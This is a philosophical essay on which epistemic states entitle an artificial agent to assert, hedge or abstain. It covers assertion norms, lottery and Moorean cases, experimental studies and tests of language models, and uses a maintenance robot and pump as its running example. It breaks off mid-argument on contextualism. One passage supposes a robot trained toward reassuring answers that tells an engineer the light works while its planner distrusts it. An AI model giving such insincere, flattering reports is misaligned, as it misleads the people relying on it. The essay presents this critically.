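# How an artificial agent should limit its assertions given its epistemic state

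## What is an assertion by an artificial agent, and what is its epistemic state?

To assert something is to put it forward as true, so that a hearer may rely on it and may ask what supports it. "There is beer in the fridge" is an assertion, and so is a doctor's "it's cancer". People take sentences produced by software in much the same way when chatbots answer medical questions, diagnostic programs report faults, and robots report a machine's condition to their operators. These systems have limited information, so something has to determine whether it is good enough for them to state a given claim flatly, only to make a weaker statement, or to say nothing.

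Philosophers of language have long argued over what entitles a speaker to assert something. Logicians and statisticians have worked, mostly separately, on how to represent what an agent believes. The designer of an artificial agent needs both lines of work to write a rule that determines the agent's output from its epistemic state. An agent's epistemic state is everything in it that bears on what it takes to be true, including stored observations, beliefs, rankings of beliefs, and probabilities.

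### Asserting, hedging and abstaining

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* distinguishes asserting something from uttering the words. Someone who says "if it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without asserting that it is. Someone reading aloud likewise utters the words without asserting them. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speaker, Robin, who says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This is absurd as a sincere statement, even though both halves could be true together (philosophers call this Moore's paradox). It makes sense if a teacher has told Robin to read the first half off a worksheet and then add a comment, because Robin then isn't vouching that the gate is closed, as someone asserting it would be.

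According to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, someone who asserts a falsehood without a good excuse becomes liable to social or moral penalties. Robert Brandom adds that a speaker who asserts a claim must defend it against fair challenges, or withdraw it if they can't. He also holds that the assertion entitles hearers to claim whatever follows from it.

A norm of assertion is a rule about the epistemic standing a speaker needs in order to assert something. Timothy Williamson, who started the current debate in 1996, gave such rules a common form: one must assert p only if p has property C. Some philosophers hold that p must be true, others that the speaker must believe it or have justification for it, and Williamson that the speaker must know it. A speaker who breaks the norm still makes an assertion, as liars do.

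A speaker who does not meet the norm for asserting p can hedge or abstain instead. To hedge is to make a weaker claim, such as "probably p" or "I believe that p", for which the speaker takes less responsibility. To abstain is to assert neither p nor its negation. A speaker who abstains by saying "I can't tell whether the gate is closed" is not committed to the claim that the gate is not closed, as a speaker who denies that it is closed would be.

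An agent also misleads its hearers when it hedges a claim for which it has excellent grounds, because they treat a weak answer as a sign of weak information. In an example from Paul Grice, A asks where John spends the summer and B replies "Somewhere in Canada." A will conclude that B doesn't know where in Canada, since a cooperative speaker who knew would have been more specific.

### A robot, a pump and a warning light

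Suppose a maintenance robot looks after a pump with a warning light. Its memory holds 24 readings, each recording the light's state and the pump's temperature at the same moment.

| | Pump hot | Pump cool |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 18 | 0 |
| Light off | 0 | 6 |

An engineer asks the robot whether the light is on exactly when the pump is hot. "Exactly when" means that the light is never on while the pump is cool and that the pump is never hot while the light is off. The question is about the pump, not just the log, so "yes" could be wrong because of a moment the robot never recorded. The robot can say yes, say no, hedge, or abstain.

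### Insincere, groundless and false answers

People may criticize an assertion because the speaker doesn't believe it, because the speaker lacks grounds for it, or because it is false. These complaints are easy to confuse, but an assertion can have one of these faults without the others, as cases in the literature on norms of assertion show.

In Jennifer Lackey's example, a teacher named Stella firmly believes in creationism but recognises that the evidence for evolution is stronger. She tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. The claim is true and she has good grounds for it, but she doesn't believe it. Someone who blurts out a hunch that happens to be right believes the claim but has no grounds for it. Now suppose a cat owner tells a friend "I have a cat at home", unaware that burglars have just taken everything in the house, including the cat. The owner believes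 the claim and has excellent grounds for it, but it is false. If the owner had denied having a cat at home, the denial would have been a lie even though it was true.

| What the speaker says | Believes it? | Has grounds? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stella's lesson on evolution | No | Yes | Yes |
| A hunch that turns out right | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I have a cat at home", after the burglary | Yes | Yes | No |
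| "I have no cat at home", after the burglary | No | No | Yes |

Most philosophers concede that the cat owner's honest answer seems proper and that the accidentally true denial does not. Stella's case is more contentious, because her assertion breaks any rule that requires belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an experiment by Markus Kneer in which ordinary speakers judged that a hunch was not enough to justify an assertion.

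The robot can go wrong in each of these ways, if "belief" means only a state that the robot stores and acts on. If its training rewarded reassuring answers, it might tell the engineer "yes" while its own planning software treats the light as unreliable. That answer would be insincere, or as close to insincere as a robot's answer can be. If it says "yes" on its first day, with an empty log, it has no grounds for the answer, even if the light turns out to work perfectly. Even with all 24 readings in memory, its "yes" may be false, for example if the pump ran hot for a minute last night while the light was off and no sensor was recording.

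Before it answers, the robot can check its beliefs and its log to see whether a claim would be insincere or groundless, but it has no further way to check whether the claim is false. So a rule that the robot can follow has to refer to its epistemic state. The designer chooses the rule in the hope that the answers it allows will mostly be true.

Belief and grounds are also easy to conflate, as an experiment on language models illustrates. Zheng and colleagues described speakers to models, specifying separately the facts, the speaker's evidence and the speaker's beliefs, and asked which sentences the speaker could say. Where the evidence showed p but the speaker believed otherwise, the models accepted only not-p. By that standard Stella, who believed in creationism despite her evidence, should have taught it. The experiment tested which assertions models accept from a described speaker, not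 whether the models' own answers go beyond their own evidence. Still, a designer who asks only for sincerity would apparently get an agent that asserts what it believes even where the evidence points the other way.

### Three ways to describe what the robot has to go on

The most literal description of an epistemic state is a store of observations. The robot's state is then its log of 24 entries, each with a light value and a temperature. A claim's grounding is the support it gets from those entries, which the robot can work out by counting. The log records how often each combination occurred, but it contains no beliefs, so the designer has to supply a rule for turning counts into phrases like "I believe" or "it is possible".

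Logicians usually start instead from a set of accepted sentences and whatever follows from them. For any sentence, the robot accepts it, accepts its negation, or accepts neither. An order of firmness ranks the accepted sentences by how reluctantly the robot would give them up. For instance, the robot might keep "my thermometer works" longer than "the light tracks the heat". The ranking matters only when new information conflicts with something the robot already accepts, and it then determines which sentences the robot gives up. The theory of such changes is called belief revision. This approach leaves out the counts of 18 and 6 unless the designer lets them influence what the robot accepts or how firmly.

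A probability distribution replaces acceptance with degrees of belief. The robot assigns each claim a credence, a number between 0 and 1, and its credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. It updates these credences on new readings by the rules of probability. The results also depend on how plausible the robot took each claim to be before the first reading. Credences alone don't determine when the robot may answer with a flat "yes", so the designer also needs something like an assertion threshold, the lowest credence at which the robot may give that answer.

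One machine could use all of these at once by keeping a log, computing credences from it and acting on a short list of accepted sentences. The choice among them matters when stating a precise limit on assertion, because rules about counts, acceptance and credences may permit different answers.

### Can a machine assert anything?

Some philosophers would deny that the robot's "yes" is an assertion at all. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for an asserter. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are meant to be true or informative, and those who deal with it must be able to sanction it. A language model that has only been pre-trained to continue text plausibly fails the first requirement. Models trained further for correctness may meet it, but they fail the second because they can't be sanctioned.

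Losing credibility counts as a sanction only if it is *bad for* the asserter, according to Butlin and Viebahn. It is not enough that people can keep track of a chatbot's credibility, or that training on human feedback makes some chatbots sensitive to how people rate them. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses of a complaint button. The thermometer responds to criticism, but the button doesn't punish it, because it has no interests to damage. They see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests either.

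Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think that simply denying that chatbots assert leaves too much unexplained. Chatbots switch between stating, asking, warning and playing a part. When challenged, they defend what they have said, give reasons or retract, as asserters do. But there are doubts about whether chatbots understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, can track what a hearer thinks, or stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. (Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, bases an argument on the doubt about hearers.) Williams and Bayne call this a dilemma and resolve it by making assertion a matter of degree. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about the day is close to asserting but not fully doing so. They place chatbots in the same intermediate category, which they call proto-assertion. The complaint-button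 thermometer doesn't qualify, since it can't explain or defend its readings.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) argues that language models can't assert because they aren't cooperative speakers, and human assertion in its central cases passes on knowledge through cooperation. Cooperative speakers take their hearer's goals into account and try to get things right for them. This is a form of respect, and in a joint enterprise anyone who receives it must return it. We have no such duty towards language models. For example, you owe someone an apology if you walk away while they are in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is still answering. The paper concludes that language models can't be showing us this respect, and so aren't cooperative speakers.

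The argument depends mostly on the step from "we owe it nothing" to "it has no such regard for us", which looks shaky. Almotahari suggests that models lack a claim on our respect because they can't suffer the harm of a conversational snub. But it isn't clear why a disposition to get things right for a hearer should require the capacity to be hurt. Almotahari also reserves "assertion" for one way of transmitting knowledge and allows that models may transmit it in another way, as reliable clocks or animal signals do.

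The remaining view attributes the assertion to someone other than the machine. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. He compared the machine to a child sent to the shop to ask for flour, who speaks the words of a request that is really her father's. This proxy view suits a company that stands behind everything its system outputs, but Williams and Bayne point out that it suits a general-purpose chatbot much less well, because it is hard to name the person whose claim the chatbot is passing on. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, objects that an assertion creates an obligation to a particular hearer, and that makers who could neither control nor foresee a sentence are poor candidates for bearing that obligation. Institutions can sometimes close this gap by requiring someone to volunteer to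 take responsibility. BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), an opinion piece on scientific publishing, says that journals need an identifiable human who guarantees the claims and takes the professional consequences, and should stop trying to establish who or what composed the text.

A fair amount of this dispute is probably about the word "assertion". Marsili holds in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* that machine outputs satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why both sides find their own answer obvious.

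We can limit what an artificial agent outputs without first deciding whether its outputs are assertions. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to belief in AI systems that shape what people know. It argues that what matters for ethics and safety is the effect these systems have on humans and other agents, whether or not they truly form justified beliefs. Suppose an engineer asks a robot whether a warning light works, and the robot wrongly answers "yes". The engineer may see that the light is dark and leave an overheating pump running. The pump burns out whether the robot asserted, proto-asserted or merely signalled that the light works. Similarly, manufacturers specify how far an ordinary thermometer's readings may stray, though nobody thinks the thermometer asserts anything.

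If a system's outputs have a descriptive function, meaning that they are supposed to be true, the system can perform that function badly, and its designer can specify which epistemic states permit which outputs. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich 2026) proposes a strict rule of this kind, under which a machine may give an unqualified verdict in a high-stakes domain only with a certificate that outsiders can check and contest.

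The philosophical dispute affects whom the rule addresses. If nobody can sanction the robot, then the "must" in "one must assert only if" applies to the people who build and deploy it, and a breach is a defect in their product or their own fault. On that reading, "the robot may assert p" means that a well-designed robot in the same epistemic state would state p without hedging.

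## Must the agent know what it asserts, or is less enough?

A designer has to decide which epistemic states are good enough for the robot to say "yes". Philosophers have proposed several rules, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out most of them. Williamson's rule requires the speaker to know p, and Matthew Weiner's requires only that p be true. Lackey and Igor Douven require that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe p, whether or not p is true and whether or not the speaker believes it. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) require only belief, which they think takes rather little evidence. Jason Stanley's rule is stricter than Williamson's and requires certainty.

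The engineer asked whether the pump's light is on exactly when the pump is hot. Under each rule, the robot must meet a different condition before it may answer "yes".

| Norm | Assert p only if | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | you know p | A belief that the light tracks the heat, good support for it, and a light that really does |
| Truth | p is true | A light that tracks the heat, whatever is in the log |
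| Reasonable belief | it is reasonable for you to believe p | Enough support for the claim, whether or not the robot's stored beliefs agree |
| Belief | you believe p | A stored belief that the light tracks the heat |
| Certainty | you are certain of p | No remaining doubt, which 24 readings can hardly provide |

The robot can't check whether it has obeyed the first two rules, but a designer can still use them as targets by comparing the robot's answers with a better instrument's readings and counting the errors. The truth norm is odd as an instruction on its own, because it lets a robot with an empty log guess "yes" as long as the light happens to work. Its defenders can derive a demand for evidence from it, since a speaker who must say only true things needs evidence that they are true. On certain assumptions, a ban on false assertion even implies that the speaker must know what it asserts.

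### The ticket that almost certainly lost

Williamson supports the knowledge norm with three observations about ordinary talk. Greenberg summarizes them clearly in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, then disputes what most philosophers conclude from them.

Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. The organizers have drawn the winner but haven't announced it, so your credence that a friend's ticket lost should be 0.999. Williamson thinks it would still be wrong to tell her flatly "Your ticket lost." The truth norm doesn't obviously explain why, because the sentence is very probably true and you have strong evidence for it. The knowledge norm does explain it if nobody can know the result from the odds alone, and many people feel that nobody can.

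Defenders of weaker norms look instead at what the hearer will infer. Weiner appeals to Grice's principles of conversation. On a natural version of this account, your friend can work out the odds herself, so she will take "Your ticket lost" to mean that you have seen the result. Peter Pagin similarly says the fault is that you mislead her about what you know. Greenberg objects that this would make it a moral fault, when the original complaint was that your evidence isn't good enough.

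The observation itself may be less reliable than it looks. Mandelkern and Dorst imagine Miriam, who holds one of 2,000 tickets and has entered the lottery instead of saving for retirement. Her friend Lucy says "That's nuts. You're not going to win the lottery!" This sounds ordinary, although Lucy's credence is only 0.9995 and on the usual view she doesn't know that Miriam will lose. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, reports that even Matthew Benton, who defends the knowledge norm, puts little weight on lottery cases because people's judgements about them differ.

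Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 bearings from a factory are sound. A diagnostic program that asserts "this bearing is sound" without examining it is like someone judging a lottery ticket by the odds. Another program measures the bearing's vibration, using a method that is wrong once in a thousand times. Both programs have a credence of 0.999, but many people would say that only the second knows the bearing is sound. If they are right, a machine that follows the knowledge norm has to track where its credences came from as well as how high they are.

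### "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do"

The second observation is a version of Moore's paradox in which the speaker denies knowing what they assert, instead of denying that they believe it, as Robin did in the sentence about the side gate. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, though it could be true of somebody.

The knowledge norm accounts for this. Suppose a speaker knew the whole sentence. She would then know that dogs bark, and she would also know that she doesn't know it. But one can know only what is true, so she would both know and not know that dogs bark. Nobody can know the sentence, so the knowledge norm forbids asserting it, though the truth norm alone does not.

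Mandelkern and Dorst reply that the sentence stays absurd even where speakers may assert what they don't know. A game show host asks a contestant when the Seven Years' War started. She says she knows only that it was in the 1700s, and the host tells her to guess. She answers, "The war started in 1760." It started in 1756, but she has done nothing wrong, and everyone knows she was guessing. Yet she still can't say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." If that sentence sounded bad because she asserts something she doesn't know, her plain answer should sound just as bad.

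The knowledge norm also fails to explain some of the absurd sentences, such as "John will bring Indian, but I'm not completely confident that he will" and "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost." To explain these in the same way, we would need a certainty norm like Stanley's, and one so strict that a grocery clerk could hardly tell anyone where to find the squash.

Mandelkern and Dorst suggest a different rule, which they call Epistemic Posturing: while asserting p, act as if you are absolutely certain of p. They compare it with giving orders. "Close the door! I don't know if you will" sounds wrong in a similar way, yet nobody thinks you may give an order only if you know the other person will obey. They admit that they can't say why such a rule should exist, and that so far it does little more than describe the pattern. Graham mentions another explanation, Peter van Elswyk's,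 that plain English statements contain a silent "I know", which would make the Moorean sentence contradict itself. But this fits the game show badly, because the contestant could not have answered "I know that the war started in 1760."

Whatever the explanation, the absurdity arises only within a single speech act. Mandelkern and Dorst note that the contestant may answer "1760" and then add, in a separate sentence, that she is only guessing. An artificial agent can therefore give an answer in one sentence and disclose its uncertainty in the next. A filter that deleted Moorean sentences from a chatbot's output would not reduce overconfidence and might remove some honest admissions of ignorance.

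### "How do you know?"

The third observation in *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion* (Turri, 2016) is that people can challenge an assertion by asking how the speaker knows it. John Turri was driving his wife to hospital to give birth and told her that they would arrive in ten minutes. Their two-year-old daughter asked, "Daddy, how you know that?" He had no good answer. He hadn't claimed to know, but the question was still appropriate, as it usually is after an assertion. Harsher versions of the challenge include "Do you really know that?" and "You don't know that!" Similarly, someone who can't answer a question about litres and quarts may say "Sorry, I don't know", even though the question wasn't about their knowledge. These responses make sense if speakers must know what they assert.

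Asking "How do you know?" also makes sense if the question is a request for reasons. As Graham points out, once a speaker has given excellent reasons, we don't say that we see the reasons but still want to hear how they know. So a rule of reasonable belief would explain the question equally well.

Mandelkern and Dorst add cases in which asking "How do you know?" is out of place. Liam is expecting John to bring dinner. He says he doesn't know what it will be, but when Mark presses him for what he thinks, he replies, "He'll get Indian. That's his favorite, after all." It would be silly of Mark to ask how Liam knows. They also notice that "Are you sure?" is an ordinary response to an assertion, while "Do you think that?" is strange and rather aggressive. This contrast is easy to explain if assertion requires belief but not certainty, because Liam's hearers can already assume he believes what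 he said but may well wonder how sure he is.

Mandelkern and Dorst accept that in many settings, such as a witness stand, people should say only what they know. The three observations show that hearers often expect knowledge, but they are much weaker evidence that asserting something without it is always wrong. Either way, the robot needs something to say when the engineer asks how it knows, and a rule requiring reasonable belief would ensure that it has something.

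### When belief and evidence come apart

Lackey calls an assertion selfless when the speaker has evidence good enough for knowledge and appreciates its strength but, for reasons unrelated to the evidence, doesn't believe the claim. One example is Stella, a creationist teacher who teaches evolution. If Stella does nothing wrong, the knowledge norm and the belief norm are both too strict, because both require speakers to believe what they assert. Lackey's own rule permits the lesson because it is reasonable for Stella to believe in evolution.

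Zheng and colleagues describe someone on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results but still steps back, expecting the glass to give way. Lackey's rule apparently allows her to say "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is." Lackey and Douven therefore have to explain why such sentences usually sound so bad, and why flat claims about lottery tickets do too.

Selfless assertions are probably unusual among people, but they could be routine in a machine, where one component holds the evidence and another determines what the system acts on. A language model may learn one answer in training and then retrieve a document that supports another. The robot's log may show the light working in all 24 readings while its planning software treats the light as unreliable. Under the belief norm, the robot should then follow the planner and tell the engineer not to trust the light, whereas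 under Lackey's rule it should follow the evidence, which may favour "yes".

I don't expect either rule to be right for every such machine. If the planner's distrust is a setting left over from an older pump, the robot should go by the log, as Stella went by her evidence. But if the distrust comes from failures in thousands of similar pumps that this robot never observed, it carries evidence of its own, and a sensible account of what is reasonable for the robot to believe has to include it. To apply Lackey's rule, the designer therefore has to decide what counts as the robot's evidence. The belief norm doesn't require that decision, but under it the robot's assertions will reflect any groundless setting.

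### Accuracy against informativeness

Mandelkern and Dorst's own rule is to say the strongest thing you believe about the question under discussion. On their account, you believe whatever follows from your best guess, and a good guess balances being likely to be true against narrowing down the possibilities.

Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that John will bring Indian food, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. He could say "He'll bring something", which is entirely safe but unhelpful. Suppose a true "something" earns 1 point, a true "Indian or Chinese" 2, and a true "Indian" 3. The table gives the average score of each answer for different penalties for being wrong.

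| Answer | Probability | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Something" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Indian or Chinese" | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| "Indian" | 0.55 | 1.65 | 1.20 | −0.60 |

With no penalty, Liam's best answer is "Indian". With a small penalty the vaguer answer is better, and with a large one the uninformative truth is best. His credences are the same throughout. Mandelkern and Dorst call the factor that varies epistemic risk aversion, and think that people adjust it to suit the conversation. This is one way for a norm to depend on context.

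The trade-off permits some improbable assertions. Claire holds 500 of 2,000 lottery tickets, and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. Asked who will win, Jill says "It'll be Claire", and Mandelkern and Dorst find this acceptable at a credence of 1/4. In another of their examples, 98 people have accepted an invitation to a gala, and each independently has a 1% chance of not turning up. The probability that all 98 come is 0.99^98, or about 37%, yet "Ninety-eight" is a natural answer to "How many guests will there be?"

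Mandelkern and Dorst answer two possible objections to counting what Jill and Liam say as assertions. The first is that Jill and Liam are predicting or guessing. They reply that anyone who wants to set guesses apart needs some way to identify them other than the weaker standard that supposedly governs them. The second is that Jill and Liam have left out an unspoken "I think". They reply that this would make "Joe will win, but I don't know" equivalent to "I think that Joe will win, but I don't know", yet only the latter is fine.

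That reply may work for theory, but the label matters a good deal to a hearer. Everyone around Liam knows that dinner hasn't arrived and that he is guessing, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine's dose can't see whether it is answering with a penalty of 0 or 5. Mandelkern and Dorst's rule seems safe for a machine only where the hearer knows roughly how much risk the machine is taking.

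On their view, two people can have the same credence that Miriam will lose, but only the one who has made up her mind may say so. A machine that stores only credences has not made up its mind about anything, so its designer must add a procedure that selects an answer. That procedure's scores and penalties then determine what the machine asserts.

### Does assertion need a rule of its own?

Williamson compares the knowledge norm to the rules of chess. Part of what makes something a chess move is that certain rules apply to it, and he thinks part of what makes an utterance an assertion is that the knowledge norm applies to it. Greenberg denies that assertion has any such special norm, whether it requires knowledge or something weaker.

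His argument has two premises. The first is that when a speaker sincerely asserts p, and it makes sense to criticize her for lacking good enough grounds, she is acting on a belief that p. The second is that one shouldn't act on epistemically faulty beliefs. If a tourist asks the way and you say "The station is round the corner" on poor evidence, your fault is like Theresa May's in calling an early election in 2017, if she lacked good evidence that she would increase her majority. In both cases someone can criticize the action as well as the belief behind it. Philosophers may still disagree about whether what makes a belief faulty is being false, being unjustified or falling short of knowledge, but on his argument that disagreement is about action in general, not just assertion.

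Greenberg excludes lies from his account and argues that they support it. If you tell a Nazi that no one is hiding under your floorboards when someone is, it would be bizarre to complain that you didn't know it to be true. Stella's case is harder for him. She is sincere in some sense when she teaches that humans evolved, but she isn't acting on a belief that they did. If she had taught this with no evidence for it, she would surely have been open to the criticism Greenberg wants to explain. Perhaps he could say that she acts on her belief about where the evidence points.

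Turri presents experimental evidence for the other side in *The distinctive "should" of assertability* (2017). Participants judged whether someone should make an assertion and rated its truth, morality, rationality, etiquette, legality and folly. Their ratings of truth best predicted their verdicts, which Turri takes as support for a norm distinctive of assertion. Greenberg could answer that we would expect the same result from a rule against acting on false beliefs.

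Greenberg's view has one attractive consequence for an artificial agent. If the robot's grounds are too weak for it to switch off the pump because of the light, its designer should at least ask why they are strong enough for it to tell the engineer to rely on the light. It can still be right for the robot to do one and not the other, because Greenberg allows that acting on a belief in one way may bring more benefit than acting on it in another.

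### What ordinary speakers permit

Much of this debate rests on philosophers' sense of what sounds right. In *The test of truth*, Turri began to test those intuitions on other people in 2013. He gave 66 online participants a story about Maria, who owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner. She checks the inventory, which is extremely accurate, and finds one listed. Half the participants read that the inventory was right, and the others read that it was wrong in this case. Maria has the same evidence in both versions. Turri then asked whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch. Graham reports that over 80% of those who read the false version said no, compared with 3% of those who read the true one.

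Later studies, which Turri describes in his book, varied knowledge directly. An employee asks Mallory, who manages a farmers' market, whether avocados have vitamin K. When the story said she knew they did, nearly everyone thought she should say so, and when it said she didn't know, nearly no one did. Knowledge multiplied the odds of a "should" verdict by almost 350. (Turri describes people as 35,000% more likely to give that verdict, which confuses odds with probabilities. A rise from 5% to 95% would multiply the odds by 361 but the probability only by 19.) The effect remained very large when both versions said Mallory believed the claim, and when both said she had evidence. In another study, Alicia looks at the water on a beach that officials have declared unsafe. The water was safe in every version, but people thought she should tell other bathers so only if she was described as knowing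 it, not if she was described as merely thinking it or being certain of it.

These results are weaker support for the knowledge norm than they first seemed, because "should" can mean either what a rule permits or what would serve someone's purposes. Maria wants to tell her guest the truth, and saying that she has the watch would defeat that purpose. Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, repeated the experiment and asked the people who said no for their reasons. Of those who could tick several answers, 91% chose that she would fail in her intention to tell the truth, and only 10% chose that she would violate the norms of conversation.

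The verdict on Maria's answer changed with the question asked. In *No Knowledge Required*, Reuter and Brössel (2018) asked whether she was permitted to answer as she did. Marsili and Wiegmann had her speak first, then asked what she should have said.

| Study | Question about Maria's false but well-supported claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turri | Should she say it? | Over 80% no |
| Marsili and Wiegmann | Should she say it? | 89% no |
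| Marsili and Wiegmann | Should she have said it? | 77.5% on her side |
| Reuter and Brössel | Should she say it? | 69% no |
| Reuter and Brössel | May she say it? | 77% yes |

In *The truth about assertion and retraction*, Kneer and Marsili review further experiments with similar results. In Kneer's studies, participants in the United States, Germany and Japan tended to accept false claims if the speaker had good evidence and to reject claims made on poor evidence.

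Defenders of the knowledge norm usually reply that Maria breaks the rule but has a good excuse, and that participants confuse having an excuse with not breaking the rule. People do sometimes make this mistake. Turri and a colleague described a driver who is speeding because her mechanic left the speedometer faulty, and about half the participants denied that she was doing anything incorrect. When participants could say that she had broken a rule inadvertently, well over 90% did. Marsili and Wiegmann offered a similar choice to the 155 people who had sided with Maria, and 139 of them still said that she had broken no rule. In a differently worded version, more people chose the excuse, but still only 26%.

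Turri still defends the knowledge requirement. In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, he reports that he could not replicate his critics' result, and that people's standard of justification for assertion itself depends heavily on whether the claim is true. More replications would help, but for now the evidence seems to favour reasonable belief as the condition for permissible assertion. Graham suggests that knowledge is instead the standard for an assertion that achieves its purpose, which would account for many of Turri's findings.

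That division suits a machine well. If the light failed during a minute that no sensor recorded, the robot's well-supported "yes" was permissible but still let the engineer down. An auditor can check the robot's records for breaches of the permission rule, and the designer can use the rate of well-supported but false answers to judge whether the rule is too lax. However, the speakers in these stories were all people, and the public may be less forgiving of a machine that says something false on good evidence.

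### Moore's paradox in twelve language models

Language models learn from what people say, so they may have picked up whatever norm people follow. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. They ran each model with its reasoning mode off and on.

They first checked whether the models recognised the paradox. They turned 200 simple claims into Moorean sentences ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), harmless sentences ending "but that's okay", and contradictions ending "but it isn't". Overall, the models judged the Moorean sentences to make sense more often than the contradictions and less often than the harmless sentences, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. When the speaker, Robin, was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance of the Moorean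 sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. Acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without, so the models were responding to more than the classroom setting.

The second part examined which norm the models applied to a speaker. It used twelve descriptions of Robin's situation, in a few of which she was not asserting anything. For each one, the models rated from 0 to 10 how likely she was to say p, not-p, that she didn't know whether p, or the Moorean sentence. The skywalk case separates the candidate norms because Robin's evidence shows that the skywalk is safe, but she believes that it isn't. A justification norm therefore lets her say that it is safe, while a belief norm lets her say that it isn't.

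The ratings from Qwen, Gemma and Haiku fitted the belief norm best, with or without reasoning. The K2 models were less consistent, and with reasoning their ratings fitted the justification norm as well as the belief norm. Every model's answer allowed Robin to say "the skywalk is not safe" against her evidence, except that of the smallest K2 model without reasoning, which was unclear.

The wording of the question weakens this finding somewhat. The models rated how *likely* Robin was to say each sentence, and frightened people on skywalks probably do say that the skywalk isn't safe. A model could predict this correctly and still answer, if asked, that she ought to go by the inspection results. The "should" in Turri's experiments combined two meanings, and the ratings here may reflect what Robin would say rather than what she is permitted to say.

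Zheng and colleagues also gave the models the listener's side. They told a model what Robin had said and asked which situations she might be in. If listeners reason about speakers, the two sets of answers should be related by

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s).

Here S(u | s) is the probability that a speaker in situation s says u, P(s) is the probability of s before the listener hears u, and L(s | u) is the probability the listener gives to s after hearing u. A listener who thinks no one in situation s would say u must rule out s on hearing it, even if s is common.

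Most of the models were inconsistent between speaking and listening. As speakers, the larger Qwen models, the Gemma models and Haiku ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that" for the frightened Robin, but as listeners they took the same sentence to come from her. Across model families, this kind of error occurred in 2–34% of the situations the models had ruled out as speakers when they didn't use reasoning, and in 27–58% when they did.

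Some of this mismatch may come from the scoring. Zheng and colleagues converted the ratings to yes or no, treating any sentence rated below a model's noise level as one Robin would never say. In the formula, though, a small probability is different from zero. If a sentence is unlikely in every situation, the listener still has to assign it to the least unlikely one.

However, the models' written reasoning also supports the main result. In 1,741 reasoning traces, the models often named Moore's paradox or stated that sincere assertion implies belief. When given the sentence with no context, they went straight from such a rule to rejecting the sentence in 70% of the traces. In the skywalk case, Haiku cited the rule every time and rejected the sentence on that basis in about half the traces, although the story explained how Robin could have evidence without belief. None of the traces contained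 an argument from her evidence and belief to what she might assert. The paper acknowledges that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. But a developer who finds that a model judges Moorean sentences correctly shouldn't assume that it did so by checking the speaker's evidence.

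## Should the standard rise when more is at stake?

Most of the rules discussed so far hold a speaker to the same standard however much depends on the answer, but people don't seem to talk that way. Turri's *Epistemic Invariantism and Speech Act Contextualism* gives a pair of cases about a front door. In the first, a family is walking to a mailbox within sight of the house, and the wife asks whether the door is locked. The husband says yes, he remembers turning the key and feeling it click. She remarks that he sometimes makes mistakes, and he repeats that it's locked.

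In the second case they are driving off for a week's holiday after a run of burglaries nearby. She asks the same question and he gives the same answer. Then she reminds him how much they would lose in a burglary, adds that the bolt sometimes clicks without locking, and asks again. He replies, "I think it's locked, but I'd better go back and check."

He has the same memory of the key both times, yet he retreats from a flat claim to a hedge. His evidence may have changed slightly, since the remark about the bolt could be news to him. Simion (2019), in *A puzzle for epistemic WAMs*, has a pair of cases without this flaw. You remember buying aspirin last month. If your sister has a mild headache, you tell her flatly that you have some at home, but if her two-year-old has a fever, you suggest stopping at the pharmacy just in case. (Small children shouldn't in fact take aspirin, but any fever medicine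 would do.)

### What changes between the mailbox and the car

Keith DeRose, an epistemic contextualist, answers that the meaning of "know" changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007) stresses that contextualism is a view about the word "know", not about knowledge itself. Whether someone counts as "tall" depends on whether the conversation is about jockeys or basketball players, and contextualists think "know" works similarly. On the walk to the mailbox, "I know it's locked" is true because the standard for knowing is low there. In the car, the same sentence is true only if the husband can rule out a bolt that clicked without locking, which he can't. The rule "assert only what you know" therefore becomes harder to satisfy, even though its wording stays the same.

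DeRose argues from two premises that what it takes for "I know that p" to be true varies with context. The first is that a speaker is well enough placed to assert p exactly when the speaker knows p. The second is that how well placed a speaker has to be to assert p varies with context.

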